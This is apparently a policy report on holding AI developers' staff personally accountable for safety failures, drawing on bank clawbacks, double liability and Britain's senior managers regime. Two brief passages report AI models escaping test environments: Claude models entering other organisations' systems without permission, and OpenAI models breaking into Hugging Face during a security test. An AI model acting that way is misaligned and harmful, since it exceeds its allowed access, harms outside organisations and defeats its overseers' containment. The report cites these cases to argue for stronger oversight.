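The best-known American case is Wells Fargo, where branch staff under heavy pressure to sell opened accounts that customers had not asked for. Regulators fined the bank $185 million in September 2016, and its chief executive, John Stumpf, faced an angry Senate hearing. The board then cancelled about $41 million of Stumpf's unvested stock and $19 million of Carrie Tolstedt's, who had run the branch network.

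A committee of independent directors investigated for six months with the help of an outside law firm. It found that senior managers had ignored warnings for more than a decade and had treated thousands of dismissed employees as rogues (Keller, 2017, *Wells Fargo Board Blames Ex-CEO, Other Exec for Much of Fake Account*). The board recovered another $28 million from Stumpf and cancelled about $47 million of Tolstedt's stock options. Wells Fargo (2017) said its actions on executive pay totalled more than $180 million. It described the clawbacks as "among the largest in corporate history" (The D&O Diary, 2017).

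Most of this was not clawback in the strict sense. The board took $107 million of it by cancelling unvested stock, on two occasions, and options, so nobody had to pay that money back. It could cancel Tolstedt's options because she had not yet exercised them. Anthropic's staff also held unexercised options, worth about $142 billion at the listing price after subtracting the cost of exercising them. A suitable clause in the option contracts would let the company cancel them after a serious failure, though it would normally need each holder's consent to add one to an existing award.

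Wells Fargo was also still profitable, and it had a functioning board with good reason to distance itself from the executives it was punishing. An AI company that had caused mass deaths might have neither the money to pursue its former leaders nor a board able to do it.

### How long should pay wait?

Deferring pay improves incentives because evidence about a person's work keeps arriving after the work is done. It is expensive because people prefer to have their money now. Someone who values money 10% less for each year of waiting would want $1.52 in four years, or $2.09 in seven, instead of $1 today. The best waiting period balances this cost against the extra evidence, so there is little point in waiting longer once most failures would have shown up.

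Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2022), in *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*, study what happens when a regulator forces a bank to defer pay for longer than its owners would choose. They find that a moderate requirement reliably makes a manager more careful only if the manager has good enough job offers elsewhere. The bank then has to offer a generous package anyway, and it can get more care by attaching conditions to that money. If the manager has poor alternatives, the effect depends on how quickly evidence arrives. A very long requirement backfires, because rewarding care becomes so expensive that the bank settles for less of it.

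Leading AI researchers have excellent job alternatives, so the theory gives some support to moderate deferral for them. But the same rule has to cover those jobs, or researchers could escape the delay by changing employers. Evidence will also arrive faster for some dangers than for others. If a model helps criminals break into computers, the problem may show within weeks of its release, but a hidden flaw that later models inherit could take years to appear. A four-year delay might therefore be longer than needed for the first problem but too short to catch the second.

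### Paying managers partly in debt

In *Inside Debt* (2011), Alex Edmans and Qi Liu argue for paying managers partly in the company's debt, such as an unsecured promise of a pension. Lenders get nothing extra if a gamble succeeds, but they lose money if the company goes bankrupt. They also have a stake in how much the company is still worth in bankruptcy, while shareholders whose shares have fallen to zero do not.

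Suppose an AI disaster bankrupts a company with $100 billion of assets, and its lenders and victims rank equally as creditors. If the claims total $200 billion, each creditor gets 50 cents on the dollar. If they total $1 trillion, each gets 10 cents. An executive whom the company owed $10 million would recover $5 million in the smaller disaster and $1 million in the larger one, so the executive would have a financial reason to limit the damage even if the company was sure to fail.

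However, the incentive weakens as losses become very large. If the claims rose from $1 trillion to $10 trillion, the executive would lose only another $900,000. Edmans and Liu also find that managers should usually hold proportionally more equity than debt, because equity motivates them to work harder to increase the company's value. More debt makes sense when bankruptcy is likely, or when a manager's effort mostly affects what would be left after bankruptcy. An AI executive with $10 million in debt and $500 million in shares would still have mainly a shareholder's incentives.

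### What recovery adds to a fall in the shares

People can easily overestimate how much clawback would add to an AI employee's potential loss. An employee might have cashed out $10 million and hold another $20 million in unvested shares. If a catastrophe cuts the share price by 90%, those shares are worth $2 million. If the company takes nothing back, the employee keeps $12 million.

| What the company can take | Extra loss, on top of the $18 million fall | Amount the person keeps |
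|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $12 million |
| The shares | $2 million | $10 million |
| The shares and 40% of the cash | $6 million | $6 million |
| Everything | $12 million | $0 |

Full recovery therefore adds only $12 million of exposure, because the fall in the share price has already wiped out $18 million of the $30 million. If a risky release adds one percentage point to the chance of catastrophe and the company has a 50% chance of collecting, recovery raises the person's expected loss by $60,000. The fall in the share price already adds $180,000 without any enforcement.

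Malus alone adds very little here, because it cancels shares that have lost nearly all their value. It would have much more effect if, for example, the company skipped a required test and the share price did not move. Cancelling the same shares would then cost the person $20 million. Malus on company stock is therefore better suited to punishing breaches of safety rules than to punishing catastrophes.

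Anthropic's founders are a harder case because most of their wealth isn't deferred pay. The company cannot cancel their original shares under a bonus plan, and the awards that Dario and Daniela Amodei received in 2026 were worth at most about 1.8% as much as those shares. Putting the original shares at risk would require the founders' agreement or a new law.

### Holding back the proceeds of share sales

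For everyone else, the most useful time to hold back money is when shares are sold for cash. A private company could require employees who take part in a tender offer to place part of the proceeds in escrow. An independent trustee would hold that money for several years and pay it out unless a safety failure had occurred. Had OpenAI applied the British minimum of 40% to its $6.6 billion tender offer in October 2025, the trustee would have received $2.64 billion and could have released $660 million a year for four years.

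The trustee should keep the money in government bonds or similarly safe assets, not in the company's own shares. Employees would also need enough cash at the time of the sale to pay their tax.

OpenAI could still do this because it is private. Anthropic lost most of its chance when it went public, but it could still attach conditions to new awards.

Longer vesting is simpler. If a company spread an $8 million grant over eight years instead of four, the employee would still have $4 million unvested after four years. But those shares would probably lose most of their value in a catastrophe anyway. Longer vesting also makes it more expensive to resign, including for people who want to leave because they think the company is unsafe. Because it only rewards employees for staying, the contract would need a separate malus clause to give them a reason to be careful.

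### Who decides, and what the law allows

British banks decide for themselves whether to cut someone's pay, under a written procedure that lets the person respond. An AI company's board could do the same, but directors who approved a release might be reluctant to call it a failure. Anthropic's board may be better placed than most, because a separate trust, not the shareholders, elects most of its members. Staff have reason to want narrow triggers and an independent decision-maker, since OpenAI's exit agreements, which it abandoned in 2024, had threatened the vested equity of people who criticised the company after leaving.

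Recovered pay usually goes back to the company. The SEC describes its clawback rule as benefiting shareholders, and in a bankruptcy the money would go to creditors. Victims would have a direct claim on the money only if the award contract or a law gave them one.

Tax makes clawback more complicated than malus. American employees pay income tax on restricted stock units when they receive the shares, and in California the top federal and state rates together come to about half. Someone who received $10 million of stock might keep about $5 million after tax. If the company later demanded the full $10 million, the employee would have to raise the other $5 million elsewhere and then seek relief from the tax authorities. Recovering only the after-tax amount would avoid this but halve the penalty. Malus avoids the problem because it cancels the award before the shares are delivered, when no tax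 is due yet.

State wage law also makes it easier to withhold pay than to recover it. California generally forbids employers to take back wages they have already paid. But in *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), the state's supreme court let a bank keep the unvested stock of an employee who had resigned, because he had not yet earned it. The law on vested equity is less certain. In *IBM v. Bajorek* (1999), a federal appeals court held that stock options were not wages under the California law, but a company that relied on this ruling to recover millions of dollars from an engineer could expect a long legal fight. Clear terms in the original award would strengthen the company's claim, though a federal statute allowing recovery would strengthen it more.

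An AI company hiring from a rival can offer new shares to replace whatever the person forfeits by leaving, and the new shares need not carry the old conditions. British banks face the same problem, and the PRA has elaborate rules to deal with it. The old bank tells the departing employee how much unvested pay they have, and the new bank may not replace more than that. The new contract must also let the old bank order a reduction if it later discovers misconduct or a failure of risk management. The new bank then has to cut the replacement award or try to recover it.

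This works only if both employers are under the same regulator. An AI company cannot impose terms on its competitors, and if it alone adopted strict recovery rules, it would probably lose people to them. Even an industry-wide American rule would not cover researchers who moved to a foreign developer.

### What companies reward now

Few American companies tie executive pay to AI. *AI in Incentive Plans* (Haggerty) reports the pay consultancy Pearl Meyer's review of about 2,500 companies' 2026 proxy statements, which describe executive pay to shareholders. Only 58 companies, about 2%, had included AI in executive incentives, and 12% of those used an explicit AI measure. Most rewarded adoption, new capabilities or business transformation. One industrial company replaced an environmental and social goal with a measure of AI use, worth about 5% of the annual bonus. A few boards considered risk.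 For example, one organisation's goals for an executive included setting guidelines for AI use and managing its risks.

Salesforce, a business software company, ties an executive stock option award to its AI business. According to Corporate Board Member's *The AI Compensation Challenge*, half of the award depends on recurring revenue from the company's AI agent and data products, and half on the number of tasks that AI agents carry out on its platform. The reported formula includes no deduction for tasks that agents do badly.

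Microsoft has gone further than most in rewarding security. After Chinese hackers broke into the company's email service in 2023, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress that cybersecurity would determine a third of the individual performance part of each senior leader's bonus from July 2024. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, also asked the board to reduce his cash bonus for the previous year, and he received $5.2 million instead of about $10.7 million. His total pay still rose to $79.1 million, so the reduction equalled about 7% of what he received. The bonus rule covers ordinary computer security rather than the dangers of advanced AI, and the board reduced a bonus it had not yet paid, which is easier than recovering one.

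No frontier AI developer is publicly known to cancel or recover pay because of an AI safety failure. OpenAI does not have to publish the terms of its share awards, so such a clause could exist without outsiders knowing. Anthropic will have to file its recovery policy with its annual report. The SEC's rule requires that policy to cover accounting corrections and allows the company to add safety failures.

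## Did personal financial exposure make bankers more careful?

Banking is the best place to look for evidence on whether personal stakes change behaviour, because thousands of banks have failed over the past two centuries and bank leaders have differed widely in how much they stood to lose. The evidence is mixed. Bankers who owned more of their bank's stock do not seem to have been more careful before the 2008 crisis, but those who could lose more than their stock do seem to have run safer banks, at least in the nineteenth century and the Great Depression.

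### Owning more stock did not help in 2008

Many economists and politicians blamed the crisis on the way banks paid their leaders. If they were right, banks should have done better when their chief executives had more of their own money in the company. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, tested this on 95 American banks. They compared each chief executive's stake in the bank at the end of 2006 with the bank's results up to the end of 2008.

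Bank chief executives already had large personal stakes in their banks. The median chief executive held shares and options worth $35.6 million, and the typical chief's holdings equalled about eight years' pay. James Cayne had about $1.06 billion in Bear Stearns, and Richard Fuld had about $912 million in Lehman Brothers.

Banks whose leaders had more to lose did worse. The study measured a leader's stake as the dollars they would gain if the share price rose by 1%. Where that figure was nearly five times as large (one standard deviation on the study's scale), shareholders' returns from July 2007 to December 2008 were 9.6 percentage points lower, and return on equity, a measure of profit, was 10.5 points lower. The estimates adjust for the banks' size and earlier performance. They also hold when investment banks are excluded, so Bear Stearns and Lehman do not explain them. The pattern was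 no different among the 54 banks that took government rescue money.

Banks that paid their chief executives large cash bonuses, a widely blamed practice, did worse, but the difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for the banks' size and market valuation. Stock options, which critics said rewarded gambles, had no clear harmful effect either.

The chief executives lost an average of $31.5 million on their shares, about half of what the shares had been worth, though the median loss was only $5.1 million. More than three-quarters reported no share sales in 2007 or 2008, and a search of official filings found no sign that any had hedged. Fahlenbrach and Stulz conclude that the executives took risks they believed would be good for shareholders and were surprised by the outcome.

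This is good evidence that a large stake in a company does not guarantee caution, but much weaker evidence that it makes people reckless. The study covers a single crisis, and bold people may be more likely both to build up big holdings and to run risky banks. The link between chief executives' stakes and shareholders' returns was also no longer statistically significant when the stakes were measured as a percentage of the bank instead of in dollars.

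The study also examines whether leaders served their shareholders, which is different from whether they protected everyone else. A bank's shareholders can gain from risks when creditors or the government's deposit insurance fund would cover the losses, so a chief executive with more stock can have more reason to take those risks. This problem is more extreme for AI developers.

### Cashing out before the crash

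*The Wages of Failure* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann, 2010) disputes the claim that those losses prove pay could not have encouraged risk. Newspaper columnists had made that claim about Cayne and Fuld, reasoning that nobody would gamble away $900 million on purpose. That figure is measured from the peak share price in early 2007, whereas the paper adds up everything that the top five executives at each bank had taken out since 2000.

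| In 2009 dollars | Bear Stearns, top five | Lehman Brothers, top five |
|---|---|---|
| Value of holdings at the start | $798 million | $601 million |
| Cash bonuses, 2000–2008 | $327 million | $164 million |
| Net proceeds from selling shares and options | $1,106 million | $850 million |
| Stock left after the collapse | $29 million | $0 |
| Total received | $1,462 million | $1,014 million |
| Gain over the starting value | $664 million | $413 million |

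Fuld received about $523 million in all. His holdings had been worth $301 million at the start, so he finished roughly $222 million ahead even though his last shares became worthless. Cayne received $388 million, only $28 million more than his holdings had been worth at the start. Investors who held either stock for the whole period lost most of their money. Neither bank took back any of the bonuses it had paid for the boom years.

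Both banks had already adopted a version of the usual remedy by making executives wait five years before selling the stock they received as pay. But most of these executives had worked there for a long time, so they could sell another batch of older stock each year. Lehman's executive team, excluding one member with incomplete records, sold 23.5 million shares from 2000 to 2007 and still had 18.8 million in 2008. Lehman also granted some options that executives could usually exercise within about a year.

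If an AI company relies on a fixed waiting period of, say, four years, all of a new employee's stock awards are at risk, but someone who has been there for eight years can sell about as much each year as they receive. To keep a long-serving leader's money at risk, the company would have to limit what share of their total holdings they can sell, perhaps until some years after they leave.

Bebchuk and colleagues show that the executives had a financial reason to pursue short-term results even if doing so created a larger risk later, but they do not claim to have shown that this reason influenced anyone. An executive who saw no danger would have behaved the same way under any pay plan. The study also covers only two banks, which the researchers picked because they had collapsed, and the leaders of banks that survived may have sold just as much stock. Some people on Wall Street also regard most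 of a bonus as salary, in which case part of the gain in the table is ordinary pay for nine years of work.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Both accept that the executives did not see the collapse coming, or they would have sold everything in 2007. They differ mainly over when to start counting the executives' gains and losses. Someone who decided in 2004 to expand into mortgage securities could expect to sell a lot of stock before any trouble, so Bebchuk and his co-authors seem right to count the money that person took out in 2005 and 2006 when judging the decision.

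Bhagat and Bolton (2011) set out both sides of the debate over bankers' pay. In their account, critics claim that excessive risks benefited executives at the expense of long-term shareholders. Even this criticism leaves out the people who lost their homes and jobs.

At the moment, Anthropic's founders resemble the bank chiefs who kept their shares. If the company's staff sell heavily as the lock-ups expire over the next year, they will more closely resemble the team at Lehman.

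### When failure cost more than the shares

For much of American history, the owners of a failed bank could lose more than their investment. Under a rule called double liability, the holder of a share with a face value of $100 could owe up to another $100. Congress applied the rule to all nationally chartered banks in the 1860s, and most states applied it to the banks they regulated. Senator John Sherman said the rule was meant to stop shareholders and directors from "engaging in hazardous operations".

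A few states kept ordinary limited liability. *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, 2021) uses records on about 4,200 state-regulated banks during the Great Depression. It matches six limited-liability states, including New Jersey and Missouri, with neighbours that had double liability, and compares banks of similar size. It counts a bank as troubled if it closed, even temporarily, if another bank took it over, or if it had to raise new capital after losses.

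Between the end of 1928 and February 1933, about 29% of the double-liability banks got into trouble, compared with about 37% of the limited-liability banks, a gap of 8.4 percentage points. The limited-liability banks had the higher rate in all eight regional pairs, and a gap this large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time.

The researchers then checked whether the limited-liability states had simply suffered worse local slumps. National banks had double liability everywhere, so differences between national banks in neighbouring states should reflect local conditions. Allowing for those differences made the estimated effect larger but less certain, and there was about a 10% probability of getting such a result by chance. The direction of the effect is convincing, but its size could be well off. The law varied between only a dozen states, which is a small sample even if each state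 had many banks.

This study is especially useful because the extra money arrived only after a bank had failed, so it could not have kept the bank open, as a larger cushion of capital would have. If double liability made banks safer, it must have done so by changing what people did.

It is less clear whether bankers or depositors changed their behaviour. In 1928 the two groups of banks had similar levels of debt and cash. The limited-liability banks may have made riskier loans, or gambled more after their first losses, and outsiders could not easily have seen either. Bank directors and managers usually owned a good deal of stock, so double liability did threaten the people making those decisions. But depositors may also have been quicker to withdraw their money from banks whose owners had only limited liability. To the extent that this explains the result, double liability worked by reassuring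 depositors rather than by making bankers careful, and that effect would not carry over to AI companies, which have no depositors.

Earlier studies of the rule had conflicting results, as Aldunate and colleagues acknowledge. Esty (1998) found that, among 84 listed banks in three states, those with limited liability had more volatile assets and share prices. Calomiris and Wilson (2004) found the opposite for asset volatility among about 40 New York banks. Using statewide figures from 1892 to 1930, Grossman (2001) found that states with limited liability had more bank failures in normal years but fewer during crises, which weakens the case for using personal liability to prevent disasters. Goodspeed (2019) found almost the reverse in an earlier period, when banks with limited liability were more likely to fail in the panic of 1837 but not in calmer years.

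The Depression study deserves more weight than most of these because it follows individual banks and compares neighbours, whereas statewide averages combine banks of very different sizes. Double liability can also backfire, which may help explain why the studies disagree. Depositors who expect the owners to compensate them have less reason to watch the bank. Wealthy people may refuse to own shares that could cost them more than they paid, leaving the bank to owners with few assets to seize. An AI company could face a similar problem if a harsh rule drove away cautious leaders with families and savings and attracted people who didn't mind risking financial ruin.

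Courts enforced the rule strictly, and owners who sold their shares after a bank got into trouble still owed the money. In some states, sellers stayed liable for up to a year if the buyer could not pay, even if the bank had been healthy at the time of the sale. Nothing similar applies to AI employees today, and a year would probably be too short for them.

States repealed double liability soon after 1933. During the Depression, many shareholders received bills for failed banks when they were short of money themselves, and most had never had a say in how the banks were run. Their anger helped to end the rule, and the new federal deposit insurance seemed to make it unnecessary. An AI law that made every engineer and small investor liable could provoke similar anger and be repealed too. Limiting liability to the people who approve training runs and releases would reduce opposition and lose little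 of the deterrent effect.

### Bankers who married before and after a change in the law

Double liability applied to passive investors as well as managers. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) uses a setting in New England that isolates the effect of managers' personal exposure. Traditional marriage law let a man's creditors claim much of the property his wife had brought into the marriage. In the nineteenth century, states passed laws that protected this property for newly married couples. A banker who had married before his state's law therefore had more to lose if his bank failed than one who had married after it.

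The study covers banks between 1867 and 1880, including the long depression that began in 1873. Banks whose managers had married after the law changed borrowed more relative to their capital. They also made more risky and fraudulent loans, took longer to admit losses, and lost more capital and deposits in the depression. These effects were strongest where the law had reduced a banker's liability the most.

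This is the banking study most relevant to AI leaders, because it compares managers who did the same job under the same bank regulation but had different amounts of household wealth at risk. Its main weakness is that the bankers' wedding dates were not randomly assigned. Those who married later were presumably younger on average, and younger managers may take more risks anyway. But age alone would not easily explain why the effects were strongest for the men whose liability fell most, so the personal stake probably did matter.

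In New England, the better-protected bankers were slower to admit losses. This is also reassuring, because people with more to lose might be expected to hide bad news for longer. But those bankers could limit the damage by acting early, and an AI executive who learns that a dangerous model has already spread might not be able to.

### Pay rules since 2010

Modern regulators have mostly worked through pay instead of liability. Britain introduced its Remuneration Code in 2010 to make bank executives think further ahead and take fewer risks. Kleymenova and Tuna (2021), in *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk*, compared the systemic risk of British banks with that of other companies before and after the change. Systemic risk covers both how much a company's troubles could damage the wider financial system and how badly the company would suffer in a general crisis. It rose for both groups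 after 2010, but less for British banks.

Chicago Booth's *Does Limiting Bankers’ Pay Work?* is slightly generous in describing the outcome of the European reforms as safer, healthier banking with some drawbacks. British banks became safer only relative to how risky they might otherwise have become, and their systemic risk still rose. The drawback was that more of their chief executives left without being forced out, compared with other British companies. Those departures could have made the banks more or less safe, depending on whether the people who left were the biggest risk-takers or the most capable managers.

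The larger difficulty is that regulators introduced the pay code in the years after the crisis, when they were also making banks hold more capital and supervising them more closely. Either of those changes could have reduced risk. Yerramilli (2025), in a presentation to an American bank regulators' conference, names Britain's 2010 code and the European Union's bonus cap as cases where other changes make the effect of the pay rules hard to isolate.

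The bonus cap limited a banker's bonus to 100% of fixed pay, or 200% if shareholders agreed. Capping bonuses removes some of the reward for a successful gamble, but it can also unintentionally reduce personal exposure, because banks can make up the difference with higher salaries, which are not subject to malus. At British banks, bonuses fell sharply relative to fixed pay after the cap took effect in 2014, both for top executives and for other staff who took important risks.

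Britain scrapped the cap in October 2023, a week after announcing the change. Yerramilli treats this as a cleaner test because fewer other things changed at the same time, and looks at everyone the banks classed as material risk takers, not only the top executives. One result is that the banks' bonus culture persisted, which suggests that regulators should not expect one new rule to quickly change how a company rewards people. The lesson for AI policy is to regulate how long pay stays at risk and mostly leave the split between salary and bonus alone.

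CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Removing Limits on Bankers’ Incentive Pay Affects Bank Risk and Value* (2025) goes further and claims that no empirical evidence shows pay restrictions are necessary or sufficient for curbing bank risk. Nobody has shown that they are sufficient, but the British results are at least some evidence that they help, even if other reforms also contributed.

Some evidence also supports paying managers partly in their company's debt. Aldunate and colleagues cite Van Bekkum (2016), who found that bank managers with more of this debt took less risk. They also cite three studies in which tying bankers more closely to ordinary shareholders led to excessive risk, hidden losses and less willingness to raise new capital. Together with the Depression results, this research suggests that the form of a person's stake matters at least as much as its size.

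### How much of this applies to AI?

The Depression study could find an effect because about a third of its banks got into trouble. Nobody will be able to measure such an effect on AI catastrophes. Suppose each developer has a 0.1% chance of causing one in any year, and that personal exposure cuts this chance by a little over a fifth, as double liability seems to have done for bank trouble. A study would then need about 275,000 years of company records under each set of rules to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With ten developers in each group, that would take more than 27,000 years.

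A personal penalty can also cover part of the damage from a bank failure. The average state bank in 1928 had debts equal to 82% of its assets, and the face value of its shares came to about half of the remaining 18%. Double liability therefore made its shareholders liable for up to 11 cents for every dollar the bank owed. If depositors stood to lose 20 cents on the dollar, the owners could in principle cover about half of that loss. By contrast, a founder who paid $20 billion towards an AI disaster that did $1 trillion of damage would cover 2% of it, and the payment would do nothing for anyone who had died.

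The size of AI fortunes makes the comparison even harder. The median bank chief's stake in 2006 was worth nearly $60 million in today's money. The average Anthropic employee holds $43.9 million, and each founder holds more than 300 times the bank chief's stake. The New England bankers could lose a comfortable home and much of the family's savings, whereas an AI founder who has already taken $280 million in cash could lose every remaining share and still be richer than almost anyone. A bigger fortune is therefore not necessarily a bigger deterrent, and none of the banking studies includes enough people this rich to test this.

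As with clawback, double liability would add little to these founders' losses once their stock had collapsed. It could take at most the $280 million that each founder had received from selling shares, or 1.4% of the $20 billion already lost. It could take more from people who had sold more. The rule would also need a new formula, because American technology companies usually give their shares a face value of a fraction of a cent. A legislature could instead make decision-makers liable for up to the amount they had received from selling shares. An executive who had sold $50 million of stock would then owe up to $50 million to victims whom the company could not pay.

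AI leaders may also be more aware of the risk of catastrophe than the bank chiefs of 2008 were. The bank chiefs kept their stock because they did not expect a crash, whereas several leaders of AI companies have said publicly that their technology could kill everyone. If they mean it, a penalty for catastrophe might influence them, because they think one could happen. But they have kept building the technology, which suggests that money is not the main influence on their decisions.

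Smaller failures would be much easier to study. Suppose developers skipped a promised safety test in 30% of releases, and putting pay at risk reduced that rate by the same proportion as in the earlier example. Researchers could probably detect the change with about 670 releases in each group, which the industry might produce within several years if regulators counted minor updates. But executives might learn to complete the tests without making their models any safer. In 1928, banks with limited liability had about as much cash and debt as neighbouring banks, and their greater fragility became clear only during the Depression.

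## What would a senior managers regime for AI developers require?

A company's board may be reluctant to cancel or recover a colleague's pay. Britain's senior managers regime gives a regulator direct power over the people who run financial firms. A version for frontier AI developers would need a new law, a list of the jobs it covers, and a regulator able to judge the work.

### How the British regime works

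After the 2008 crisis, British regulators struggled to punish the people who had run the failed banks. A parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that top bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and now covers most regulated financial firms. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) runs the regime with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how firms treat customers and behave in markets.

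HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) explains that a firm must get the regulator's consent before it appoints a senior manager, and that the regulator considers whether the candidate is "fit and proper", meaning honest, competent and financially sound. The law allows three months for a decision, but the PRA recently decided 98% of applications within two, according to the FCA.

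Each application includes a statement of responsibilities, which sets out the parts of the business the manager will run. The firm also keeps a map of how the statements fit together, so that every important job has someone responsible for it.

If the firm later breaks a rule, the regulator can act against the manager responsible for that part of the business. It must prove that the manager did not take the steps a person in that job could reasonably be expected to take. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove they had acted reasonably, but dropped the idea before it took effect.

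Senior managers must also follow conduct rules, which require them to control their area effectively, make sure it complies with regulation, delegate only to suitable people, and tell the regulator anything it would reasonably expect to know. If a manager breaks these rules, the regulator can criticise them publicly, suspend their approval, fine them any amount or ban them from the industry. The firm is not allowed to pay the fine or buy insurance against it, although insurance can cover legal defence costs. An American version would have to override the Californian law that makes employers cover losses their staff suffer in doing their jobs.

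Under a separate criminal offence, senior managers of banks can go to prison for up to seven years for taking a decision that causes the bank to fail, or for not trying to stop one. Prosecutors must prove that the manager knew of the risk and that their conduct fell far below what anyone could reasonably expect. No prosecution is publicly known. Few British banks have failed since the law took effect in 2016, and it would be hard to prove that one decision caused a bank to fail.

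A similar offence for AI catastrophes would face the same problem of proving causation. AI leaders have publicly warned of extinction, which might make it easier for prosecutors to show that an executive knew of the risk. But a general belief that AI is dangerous doesn't prove that the executive knew a particular release was dangerous.

### The manager who trusted a letter

The closest British case to an AI failure is the 2018 computer failure at TSB, a bank with about 5.2 million customers. TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new platform over a weekend in April. Online, mobile and telephone banking failed, all 550 branches had problems, and TSB did not fully resolve them until December. The Bank of England put TSB's fines at £48.65 million. In April 2023 the PRA also fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca. This was the first British penalty for breaking a senior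 manager conduct rule, according to the law firm Linklaters' *PRA takes the UK's first enforcement action*.

Abarca's statement of responsibilities put him in charge of designing and managing the move. He was also responsible for TSB's dealings with SABIS, a sister company that was building the platform and would run it. Before joining TSB, he had been chief executive of SABIS's Spanish arm.

About two weeks before the move, SABIS wrote to TSB that it was confident the platform was ready. Some tests were unfinished, and the letter relied partly on assurances from SABIS's suppliers, which came with caveats. Abarca told the board that he was satisfied with the letter, but the board's papers did not include it. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) criticises him for not checking whether SABIS had questioned its suppliers' assurances. He also failed to make sure TSB formally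 reassessed SABIS after problems with the few services already moved.

Abarca broke the rule by relying too heavily on people he was supposed to check. The PRA did not find that he had been reckless or dishonest. It accepted that he had always believed the move would go ahead only when the platform was ready, and he had helped to postpone it once.

An AI executive could easily make the same mistake. As a launch date approaches, the executive might tell the board that everything looks fine because the testing team or an outside contractor said so. Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its Claude models got onto the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Under a regime like Britain's, a named manager would have been expected to check that those environments were cut off from the internet, rather than just take the word of whoever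 set them up.

The size and timing of Abarca's penalty make it a weak deterrent. The PRA started with £116,600, 15% of his annual income of £777,357, and took off 30% because he settled early. That left £81,620, or about five and a half weeks' pay. The PRA decided it did not need to raise the fine to deter others. The penalty also came five years after the failure that prompted the investigation. British regulators can punish carelessness that has not yet hurt anyone, but in this case they acted only after customers had lost access to their money.

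### Many investigations, few penalties

*PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, reports that the FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers in April 2022. Yet nobody was fined for breaking a rule specific to senior managers until the regime was seven years old. In 2018 the regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower, but under a conduct rule that also covers more junior staff. An investigation may deter people even if it ends without a penalty, because it can hold up a career for years.

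The evidence on behaviour comes mainly from asking the people involved. When the PRA surveyed firms in 2020, about 95% said the regime had improved how individuals behaved, though firms have a reason to tell a regulator that its rules are working. Australia introduced a similar regime for banks in 2018 and later extended it to insurers and pension funds. It punishes managers who fail in their duties with disqualification and lost bonuses instead of fines. Elizabeth Sheedy and Dominic Canestrari-Soh of Macquarie University interviewed people subject to the Australian rules and reported that they had become more diligent about risk.

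This is much weaker evidence than the research on New England bankers, which measured what happened to the banks. A manager may feel more careful and keep better records without making the firm any safer. Ireland, Hong Kong and Singapore have also adopted rules or guidelines on managers' accountability, so researchers may eventually have better comparisons.

### Britain is cutting the regime back

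The British government and its regulators want to halve the cost of the regime while keeping senior managers accountable. Most complaints concern its certification part, which covers staff below senior management who could do significant harm in their jobs. Employers must confirm every year that these staff are fit for their roles. Large firms told HM Treasury that this meant thousands of assessments, and several said the certificate had become a formality.

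In October 2026 the regulators proposed to scrap formal certification for about 139,000 people. EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) reports that the FCA expects the full set of proposals to save firms £229.9 million a year, or 53% of what the regime costs them. Firms could also fill some senior jobs by notifying the regulator instead of waiting for approval. Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* reports that lawyers warn this could let in "bad apples". The FCA itself says it could end up with less information and fewer ways to prevent harm.

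Critics of an AI regime could fairly cite this history as a warning about paperwork, but much of the burden came from covering so many people. An AI law could leave out certification altogether. If a dozen developers each named ten managers, the regulator would have 120 people to supervise. It could look closely at each of them and keep the approval step that Britain is relaxing.

### Banks that use AI

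British regulators already hold senior managers responsible for the AI used in the parts of the business they run. The head of retail lending, for example, is responsible for the AI that helps decide who gets a loan. *AI Governance Is Becoming a Named Accountability* (Noon, 2026) explains that the regulators chose this approach after considering a separate AI role, which most of the feedback opposed.

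Managers complain that they do not know what this requires. In January 2026 a parliamentary committee asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year. The committee had heard that some managers struggled to assess opaque AI tools, and that fear of personal liability might be slowing the adoption of AI.

The law firm Addleshaw Goddard gives the example of a manager who approves an AI tool after a successful trial, knowing that it may sometimes fail in ways nobody can prevent. The tool cuts a month's wait to two days and reaches the same result as before for 95% of customers, but seriously harms the other 5%. The firm thinks there would be strong arguments that the manager was not personally to blame, but considers the point arguable under current rules.

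This debate is about companies that use AI. If a model from OpenAI gave a British bank's customers terrible advice, the regulators could investigate the bank's managers but not the people at OpenAI who trained and released the model. The committee also wanted regulators to designate major AI suppliers as critical to the financial system, which would put them under supervision as companies. Neither step would make anyone at an AI developer personally responsible for a catastrophe outside finance.

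### Which jobs would the law name?

A regime for developers would have to cover the decisions that could lead to a catastrophe, including some made long before a product launch. The table shows one possible set of roles, with example steps that a regulator would need to develop with technical experts.

| Named manager | Main responsibility | Example of a reasonable step |
|---|---|---|
| Head of training | Starting and continuing large training runs | Decide in advance which test results would pause a run |
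| Head of release | Releasing a model or weakening its safeguards | Read the full test results and any written objections |
| Head of internal deployment | Use of unreleased models inside the company | Check that test environments are really isolated |
| Head of security | Protecting models and research computers from theft and misuse | Hire outsiders to attempt a break-in, and fix what they find |
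| Head of incident reporting | Telling the regulator about failures and near misses | Make sure staff reports arrive unedited |
| Chief executive | Budgets, deadlines and anything no one else owns | Delay a launch when another named manager objects |

Internal deployment needs its own manager because a model can do damage before any customer uses it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the New York Times later reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' security months earlier. With a named manager, an investigator could start by asking that person whether they had heard those concerns and what they had done in response.

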